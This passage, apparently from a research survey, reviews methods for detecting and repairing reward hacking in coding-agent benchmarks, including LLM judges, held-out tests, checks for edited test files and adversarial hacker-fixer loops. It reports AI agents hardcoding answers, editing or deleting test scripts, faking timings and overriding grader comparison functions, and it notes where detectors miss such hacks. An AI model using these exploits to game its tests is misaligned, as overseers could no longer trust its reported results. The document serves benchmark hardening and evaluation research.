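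The study can't show whether the static findings helped, because no judge examined the patches without them. The combined setting adds the bug report, not another detector, and the report may account for much of the result. When the same four judges read only the reports, with guidance on what to look for, they classified 62.3% correctly. The comparison is rough because they were classifying reports instead of patches, but it suggests that the patch and the static findings added fairly little to the information in the report.

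The results by type of attack are more useful for someone designing an audit:

- **Command execution and deserialization** (loading stored objects in a way that can run code): Semgrep did best on these, because the patch has to call a function with a known dangerous name. The judges did worse than on a rule-based reading, although they had the rule's findings in front of them.
- **Path traversal** (writing to a location the attacker chooses) **and denial of service** (making the program do an enormous amount of work): Semgrep was weak on these, and the judges improved considerably on it. Whether such code is dangerous depends on where its inputs come from.
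- **Weak hashing** (protecting sensitive values with an outdated algorithm): Semgrep's results fell in between, since some cases match a rule and others look like ordinary compatibility code.

In the combined setting, results still varied by type for three of the four judges. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was consistent across all five types and had the best overall accuracy, 75.8%.

The judges' losses on the easy attacks suggest that some static findings should stand whatever the model concludes. An auditor could keep all matches to a few very reliable rules and let the model filter the rest. Trad and colleagues found that the most common explanation for the combined detector's misses, in 359 cases, was that the judge mistook the harmful code for part of an ordinary fix or feature.

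Each stage probably plays the same role in detecting gamed tests, but the percentages may be quite different. Security rules draw on decades of known dangerous functions, while a patch that returns the right answer only for the tested input may contain nothing unusual except a number.

### Judges, held-out tests and checks for edited files

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared three ways of detecting reward hacking in finished solutions to 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems. Each agent got a folder with the problem, a solution file, the test cases and the script that runs them, and could edit all of it. The researchers held back 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent.

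A solution that passes the visible tests but fails a held-out one is suspicious, because hardcoded answers don't work on new inputs. A second check looks for edited or deleted test files. An LLM judge then reads the problem and the finished solution, but not the tests or the trajectory. Last, people review the flagged cases.

The agents were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the 145 problems with sound tests, the review confirmed only five reward hacks in 435 attempts:

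| Method | Hacks found | Flags that weren't hacks | What it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | 2 of 5 | 4 honest solutions and 3 heuristic ones | Two solutions with stored answers that failed even the visible tests, and one edited test script |
| Check for changed test files | 1 of 5 | 5 deletions after the tests had passed | All four solutions with stored answers |
| GPT-5 as judge, on Codex and Claude only | 4 of 4 | 1 honest solution | None that the review found |

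The heuristic solutions work for many inputs without solving the problem in general, for instance by searching small cases properly and returning 0 for all large ones. Gabor and colleagues count these as undesirable but not as reward hacking. Held-out tests don't reliably catch them. Three of Claude's heuristic solutions passed every visible and held-out test because LiveCodeBench's test cases weren't varied enough to expose them.

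Gabor and colleagues conclude that the judge is highly effective and that held-out tests add very little to it. The direction of this finding is believable, but the samples are tiny, and the judge's perfect recall on sound problems is based on only four hacks. Reviewers also checked only a few of the solutions that no method had flagged, so a hack that all three methods missed would probably not appear in the results.

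The check for changed files did catch something the other two methods couldn't. Gemini once removed the time limit from the test script and then submitted a correct solution. Held-out tests pass on a correct solution, and a judge that reads only the solution can't see that the script was edited. This edit didn't affect the result, but the other two methods would also miss one that did. The five deletions were harmless too, and the researchers attribute them to Gemini's habit of cleaning up after itself.

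The other nine problems had faulty tests, which rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem. The three agents hacked these in 9 of 27 attempts, far more often than the problems with sound tests. The judges also did worse on them. Over all 308 solutions from Codex and Claude, the GPT-5 judge missed 2 of 12 hacks and wrongly flagged about 1% of the rest. Both misses were on a problem with an incorrect test case. The judge couldn't see the test, so code written to satisfy it looked like an honest mistake. Showing the judge the tests might have fixed this, but the researchers didn't try it.

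The value of held-out tests depends on the purpose of the audit. Two of the hacks they missed had failed the visible tests, so those hacks earned no credit and couldn't inflate a score. Missing them matters when measuring how often models try to cheat, but not when correcting a leaderboard. *ImpossibleBench* has the same limitation because it counts only attempts that pass. Held-out tests usually cost less than a judge, and persuasive text in a submission can't change their results.

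### Auditing a few solutions and sharing the tests

TestJack's full audit is expensive because it examines every passing solution separately. The published costs imply a total of about $26,000 for the 2,931 passes on DeepSWE, SkillsBench and SWE-Marathon, or roughly $9 per solution. Yao and colleagues therefore built a cheaper variant, based on the observation that different solutions to a task often fail in the same way.

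Detection begins with task analysis. An agent reads the prompt, the existing tests and the reference patch, looks for requirements that no test covers, and writes new tests for them. It revises or discards any test that the reference patch fails. The agent does this once per task, however many solutions there are.

The variant then runs the new tests on every solution and picks one of the survivors at random for a full audit. If the audit produces a witness test, the variant runs it on all the remaining solutions and refutes every one that fails. If the audit finds nothing, the variant sets the solution aside as clean. It then picks another solution, up to a limit of three audits per task. DeepSWE has about 25 passing solutions per task, so most of the saving comes from auditing only three of them.

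The variant cost $4,037, or 15.4% of the full audit's cost, and recovered 72.4% of its refutations. Yao and colleagues also ran the task analysis without the random audits:

| Method | Solutions refuted | Full audit's refutations recovered | Its own refutations that the full audit also made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task analysis alone | 345 | 13.4% | 49.3% |
| Task analysis and random audits | 1,863 | 72.4% | 49.2% |

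Task analysis alone did about as well as SWE-ABS, which also writes its tests before it is given any solutions. Adding the random audits increased the number of recovered refutations by a factor of more than five.

The ablation is half complete because Yao and colleagues didn't run the random audits without the task analysis. Random audits might have found most of the same faults anyway, in which case the task analysis adds almost nothing. Or the early tests might help by removing the obvious failures, leaving the three expensive audits for subtler ones. On SkillsBench, task analysis refuted no solutions, but that benchmark contributed only 55 passes.

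The full audit also refuted nearly half of the solutions that the variant refuted, but it had accepted the other 950 or so. Yao and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to vague prompts. A doubtful test counts against a single solution in the full audit, but in the variant it can refute every solution to the task without the reviewer agent reconsidering it for each one.

This explanation raises a problem for the full audit too. Yao and colleagues argue that sharing a witness test is sound because the test checks a requirement of the task, whichever solution prompted it. If they are right, the 950 solutions violate their tasks and the full audit missed them. If the shared tests are unfair, they were also unfair to the solutions for which TestJack first wrote them, so some of the full audit's refutations are wrong. Probably both happen. The variant's 49.2% precision and 72.4% recall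 therefore measure its agreement with the full audit, not its accuracy in finding real faults.

The variant works best when many solutions share a few faults. If each solution to a task has its own fault, three audits will find at most a few of them. On SWE-Marathon, which had just 28 passing solutions, the variant recovered only 40% of the refutations, and the saving was 53.7%.

### The stages compared

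The costs below cover model calls but not the container time for running tests. They come from different models and datasets, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

| Stage | Cost | What it finds alone | What it misses | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static checks | No model calls | Dangerous calls, loose permissions, exposed answers | Missing tests, most errors of logic | Weak: BenchJack has no run without them, and Trad and colleagues studied insecure patches |
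| Model that reads the evaluation code | About $0.29 per task for five models together | Mismatches between the task, tests and reference; 20 of 24 known issues in BIXBench | Flaws that appear only when the code runs | Moderate: experts had identified the issues independently, but there were few |
| Attacker that writes exploits | About 3 to 7 cents per task for a single round | Wrong patches that pass | Tricks the attacker doesn't think of, and loose tolerances | Strong that a confirmed exploit works, weak on how many remain |
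| Comparison with the reference patch | Nothing for a text match, one written probe otherwise | Correct fixes among the supposed exploits; cleared 3 of 14 flagged tasks | Faults on inputs that nobody tried, or that the reference shares | Moderate: executed checks, but small samples |
| Held-out tests | No model calls | Stored answers; 2 of 5 hacks in *EvilGenie* | Heuristics that happen to pass, edited test files | Weak: very few hacks |
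| Check for changed test files | No model calls | Edited or deleted tests; 1 of 5 hacks in *EvilGenie* | Anything inside the solution | Weak for the rate, though a recorded edit is certain |
| LLM judge of finished solutions | At least one call per solution | 86% to 89% of known hacks on short problems | 35% to 58% of known hacks in larger projects | Moderate: labels known by construction, but older models |
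| TestJack's full audit | About $9 per passing solution | Violations of the prompt, each with a test that anyone can rerun | Copied fixes, and faults it overlooks in a particular patch | Moderate: executable evidence, but a model decides which tests are fair |
| TestJack's low-cost variant | About $1.40 per passing solution | 72.4% of the full audit's refutations | Faults unique to solutions it never samples | Weak to moderate: measured only against the full audit |

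## Repairing flagged tests and attacking them again

A curator who finds a hackable task can drop it or repair it. Repair keeps the task, but it can easily block one exploit without fixing the flaw that allowed it. For example, adding [2, 1] to the sorting suite's three fixed lists rejects the submission that stored three answers. A curator who reruns only that submission will think the suite is fixed, but an attacker that can read the tests will store a fourth answer. The flaw is that the inputs never change, so a test that draws new lists on every run and compares the results with a trusted sorting function would stop both submissions.

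Attacking the repaired task again therefore also tests the first audit. If a new exploit works for the same reason as the old one, the audit found one way to use the flaw but did not identify the flaw itself. If it works for a different reason, the audit missed another flaw. If the attack fails, the repair has withstood that attacker with that level of access and number of attempts.

### New exploits after the first patch

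In their work on BenchJack, Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent each benchmark's exploit and list of flaws and had it patch the benchmark. Almost all of the original exploits failed when rerun on the patched benchmarks. They then had BenchJack audit the patched benchmarks and write new exploits. Only four of the patches cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still highly exploitable.

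Wang and colleagues continued with four benchmarks that had responded well to patching: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After three rounds of attack and repair, BenchJack could no longer hack any task in WebArena or OSWorld, and could hack fewer than 10% of tasks in the other two. They summarize this as a fall from near 100% to under 10%, although the AgentBench exploit had initially passed only a third of the tasks. They also chose these four because their designs were more secure, so the result is weak evidence of how well repair would work on the other six.

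### Why shared environments resist patching

Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to benchmark design. Patches held where the agent and grader were well isolated and the grader read structured results. They failed where the agent's code and the grader ran together, because a patch to the code doesn't change who controls the environment.

In SWE-bench, for example, maintainers could delete any conftest.py that an agent adds. But pytest also reads settings from other files, and the tests have to import the project code that the agent has just edited, so the agent's code would still run in the process that decides the result. Designs don't divide cleanly into good and bad, however, since SWE-bench Pro kept its parser in the agent's container and its patch still held up fairly well.

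Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, describe repeated attacks and repairs on one task, fixing a calculation in Astropy. Their system first moved grading to a fresh container but copied in the agent's whole project folder, so the agent could supply its own tests. A repair limited the copy to the one relevant source file and added tests that the agent couldn't replace. The tests still had to import that file, and the attacker used it to disable the NumPy function that compared results. The next repair added a separate comparison function, but code in the attacker's file overwrote it, so another repair put the comparisons directly into the tests. Later attacks made up answers for the test cases, skipped tests or ended the run early, and each led to another repair.

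Claude Opus 5 then attacked the final version three times with access to the grader's code and failed each time. It succeeded in all three attacks on a version that had been repaired only once, using exploits collected in advance. That version still relied on the NumPy function, because nobody had attacked the tests after the repair and discovered that relying on it was unsafe.

### An attacker, a fixer and a solver

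A grader that rejects every submission can't be hacked, so a falling attack rate is good news only if honest solutions still pass. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, build this check into the repair process. Each round has three steps:

1. The attacker tries to earn full reward without solving the task. It gets up to three attempts and can see its earlier failures. If all three fail, the loop ends.
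2. The fixer reads the successful attack and edits a copy of the grader to block it. It can also decide that the attacker solved the task honestly and change nothing.
3. The solver attempts the task honestly. If it passes, the loop keeps the edit. Otherwise the loop undoes the edit and shows the fixer what went wrong.

The attacker can read the grader's code, which helps a weaker model find exploits that a stronger one might find without seeing it. Fixers working on different tasks also share repairs to common evaluation code. Gemini 3 Flash was both the attacker and the fixer, and the researchers then tested the repaired graders with stronger models.

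The researchers first tried KernelBench, where a submission must be a correct graphics processor program that runs faster than a reference program. In one known exploit, the submission tampers with the clock so that its running time appears to be zero. All the tasks share one grader, so they evaluated the version from a single task. Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks succeeded 76% of the time before the repairs and never afterwards. When it followed exploits that other teams had published, its success rate fell from 62% to zero.

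However, these runs saved time by using the reference solution in place of a solver. Along with the exploits, the fixers blocked PyTorch's standard function for loading custom GPU code, which is the function the task's instructions demonstrate. The reference still passed because it doesn't use this function, but the final grader rejected every honest solution in the evaluation. The researchers had to add a step that relaxed the excessive defenses. After that, 98% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts passed and the attacks still failed.

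A low attack success rate can be misleading on its own, because a grader that accepts almost nothing will also stop attacks. The fifth-round grader stopped all of Gemini's unaided attacks, but it also rejected all of Gemini's honest attempts. After the researchers relaxed it, 61% of the unaided attacks succeeded.

On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, a model acted as the solver in every round. The success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's unaided attacks fell from 39.2% to 16.7%, and that of attacks based on published exploits fell from 50% to 39%. Its honest pass rate also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. A patch only has to let one honest attempt pass, so it can still block other valid approaches. In a task about debugging logistic regression (a standard statistical model), the fixer added tests that compared the program's gradients with a reference. These tests stopped attackers from faking success but also rejected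 solutions that added regularization, an ordinary technique that changes the gradients.

Some tasks can't be repaired by changing the grader. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. The grader runs in a container without access to the underlying disk, so it can't detect whether the agent overwrote the file or only deleted it.

### Isolating the grader before repairing it

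Zeng and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the hacker-fixer loop, added two things to it. Before the first attack, their system moves the grader into its own sandbox. It runs the reference solution to see which files change, then copies only the files in those locations from the agent's environment into the sandbox. The initial list of locations is broad, and fixers can shorten it later.

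Three checks also make it harder for a bad repair to get through. First, a reviewer model rejects edits that weaken the tests or change what the task asks for. The system then replays saved honest solutions, all of which must pass. Finally, a solver that hasn't seen the reference or the grader attempts the task from scratch. In one case, the repaired tests accepted all 11 saved solutions but failed the new solver, because they no longer copied a file that its approach needed.

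GPT-5.6 Luna carried out up to 15 rounds of repair on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. The aim was to see whether a weaker model could protect tasks from stronger ones. These are the results for attacks and honest attempts by Claude Opus 5:

| State of the grader | Honest attempts that pass | Blind attacks that succeed | White-box attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
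| Isolated, no repairs | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| Isolated, one repair from up to 15 collected exploits | 93.8% | 24.5% | 83.3% |
| Isolated, two rounds | 92.8% | 18.3% | 76.8% |
| Isolated, 15 rounds | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

The main result is the fall from 69.9% to 12.1%, and isolation alone accounts for about two thirds of it. With repairs but no isolation, blind attacks still succeeded 33.3% of the time. This fits BenchJack's results, where patches to shared environments did little.

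Most white-box attacks still work after 15 rounds. The blind rate of 12.1% is the better guide to what to expect on a leaderboard, but a model in training could eventually exceed it. After the second round, the blind rate fell by only six more points while the white-box rate fell by almost 14, so a curator who ran only blind attacks might stop too early.

Rerunning old exploits is an even weaker test of a repair. On the original graders, telling Opus 5 about published exploits raised its success from 69.9% to 95.4%. After isolation, the same information lowered it from 30.1% to 18.3%, presumably because the model spent its attempts on tricks that no longer worked.

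The extra checks on repairs matter too. Without any of them, blind attacks fell further, to 7.5%, but only 71.2% of honest attempts passed.

Results may be worse on other tasks, because the 102 tasks were ones that Luna could solve and for which the researchers had saved honest solutions. On 155 tasks from SETA, a large collection of automatically generated terminal tasks, the success rate of Opus 5's blind attacks fell from 90.1% to 35.1% after repair. SETA is probably closer to what a developer would use for training. The results also depend on a language model's judgment of which passing attacks were real hacks.

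### Repair tests that reject the reference patch

For tasks graded by a test suite, the obvious repair is to add a test that the exploit fails. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write such tests for the 11 tasks flagged for repair based on his environment quality score. He ran each test on the reference patch before using it. Of the 105 tests that clearly passed or failed, 65 (61.9%) failed. He also examined six faulty tests from a run that had skipped this check. One expected Django's `escape()` function to decode special characters in web pages, but the function is meant to encode them. Another called a function with the same argument twice, which is an error in Python.

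If a curator added one of these tests without running it, the reference patch would no longer pass. The test might still appear to work, because it would reject the exploit along with everything else.

Rajan also had an LLM judge read each test and decide whether the test would block its exploit. In the run that skipped the reference check, the judge's verdicts implied that 7 of the 8 hackable tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

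Across four versions of the repair loop, the judge returned 92 verdicts that a test would block an exploit. Running the tests could confirm or refute 61 of them, and 31 were correct. In 14 of the wrong verdicts, the test rejected the reference patch, and in the other 16 it accepted both the reference patch and the exploit. Checking the reference patch first eliminated the first kind of error, but in the runs with that check, the judge was still wrong in 16 of the 42 verdicts that could be tested.

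The first version of Rajan's paper, from June 2026, relied on the judge and reported 9 of 11 tasks repaired. At most eight could have been repaired, since three of the 11 were never hackable. Rajan withdrew the claim, but Gupta and Joshi still report in their October survey that the loop "repaired 9 of 11 hackable code tasks for $3.60".

Rajan also found two bugs in his own pipeline. Some runs had targeted the wrong exploits because a later experiment had overwritten the file of exploits. Also, when a patch didn't apply cleanly, one script applied whatever parts fitted and ran the tests anyway. This can easily produce a false success. If most of an exploit is missing, the original bug is still there, and a test can fail because of that bug even if it couldn't catch the complete exploit. The corrected script reports an error unless the whole patch applies.

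His later repairs count only if the test, when run, accepts the reference and rejects the wrong patch. Of 324 patches in SWE-smith's training data that models had judged wrong, 290 now have such a test, as do all nine wrong fixes he found in Open-SWE-Traces. These results are consistent with the 61.9% failure rate because that rate counts individual tests, whereas each wrong patch needs only one test that works.

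These 290 tests are good evidence that models can write repairs that block known mistakes. Rajan doesn't report attacking the repaired tasks again, so it's unclear whether the repairs also block new ones. A test can also accept the reference solution but reject a different correct one. Replaying several honest solutions, as Zeng and colleagues do, would catch some of these cases.

### What repair costs when people do it

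According to Rajan, SWE-bench Pro's maintainers repaired or retired 480 of its original 731 tasks for V2, which took 404 engineer-hours. That is about 50 minutes per changed task, if all the time went on those tasks. Rajan's attacker could still hack 23 of the 100 tasks he sampled from V2. Nobody seems to have run the same attack on the original version, so this result doesn't show how much the repair helped.

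Terminal-Bench 2.1 is a similar case. Its maintainers repaired problems in about 30% of version 2.0's tasks, with people approving the changes. Rajan had found four wrong solutions, on two tasks, that passed version 2.0's graders, and he reports that version 2.1 fixes none of them. Four is a small number, but the repairs addressed problems found in the maintainers' own review, and a separate attack can find others.

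### Training on leaky and repaired tests

Repairing a test corrects a leaderboard as soon as wrong solutions stop passing. It's less clear how much repair improves a model trained on the tests. The most careful experiment is Zhang's (2026) in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, which produced the 0.20-point difference that Gupta and Joshi report. Zhang preregistered the experiment, committing to the main analysis before seeing the data.

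Zhang trained two copies of a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, on the same 250 short Python problems from the MBPP collection. One copy's reward came from the original tests, about three per problem, and the other's came from a different set of about 105 per problem. Everything else was the same, and Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds. After 400 training steps, Zhang graded both copies on 292 new problems using the larger kind of test suite.

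The copy trained on the larger suites did better by 0.20 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.74. Zhang had decided in advance that a gap below 1.5 points would count as small. The small gap is notable because the grading should, if anything, favor that copy. The gap also stayed within the 1.5-point limit for two other small models.

Zhang reviewed all 2,821 rewarded programs that had passed the original, weak tests but failed the larger suites, and classed 47.6% as wrong. The rest failed for other reasons, such as a faulty extra test. But the share of wrong passes didn't grow during training, and the untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. Correct and wrong programs get the same reward when they pass, so the reward doesn't favor the wrong ones. Zhang interprets this to mean that training kept errors the model already made and didn't teach it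 to exploit the tests.

 

This result is reassuring about honest mistakes in small programs, but it may not extend to agents, which have many more ways to affect their scores. When models did learn to trigger a grading error, as in the "python" experiment that Gupta and Joshi report, the damage was severe. Zhang also limits the claim to models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and to 400 steps.

The experiment is useful for deciding what to repair first. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the model before training and measured how often those that passed the original tests failed the larger suite. This failure rate predicted quite well which problems would reward wrong code during training (a rank correlation of 0.80). The errors were also concentrated in a few test suites. According to Gupta and Joshi, repairing the 18 worst suites removes about half of the errors.

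Some evidence points in the other direction. Rajan cites *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which strengthened the tests in R2E-Gym and two other collections of agent tasks and reported gains from training. These tasks are much closer to the ones developers use for coding agents. But the paper's subtitle describes a joint redesign of models and systems, so the stronger tests may not be the only cause of the gains.

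The two results are compatible, since stronger tests could matter more for agents on large projects than for small models on short problems. To find out, someone would have to train the same agent on the same tasks twice, once with the original tests and once with the repaired ones, using equal compute, and grade both versions with tests that neither had trained on. Zeng and colleagues leave the effect of their repairs on training to future work.
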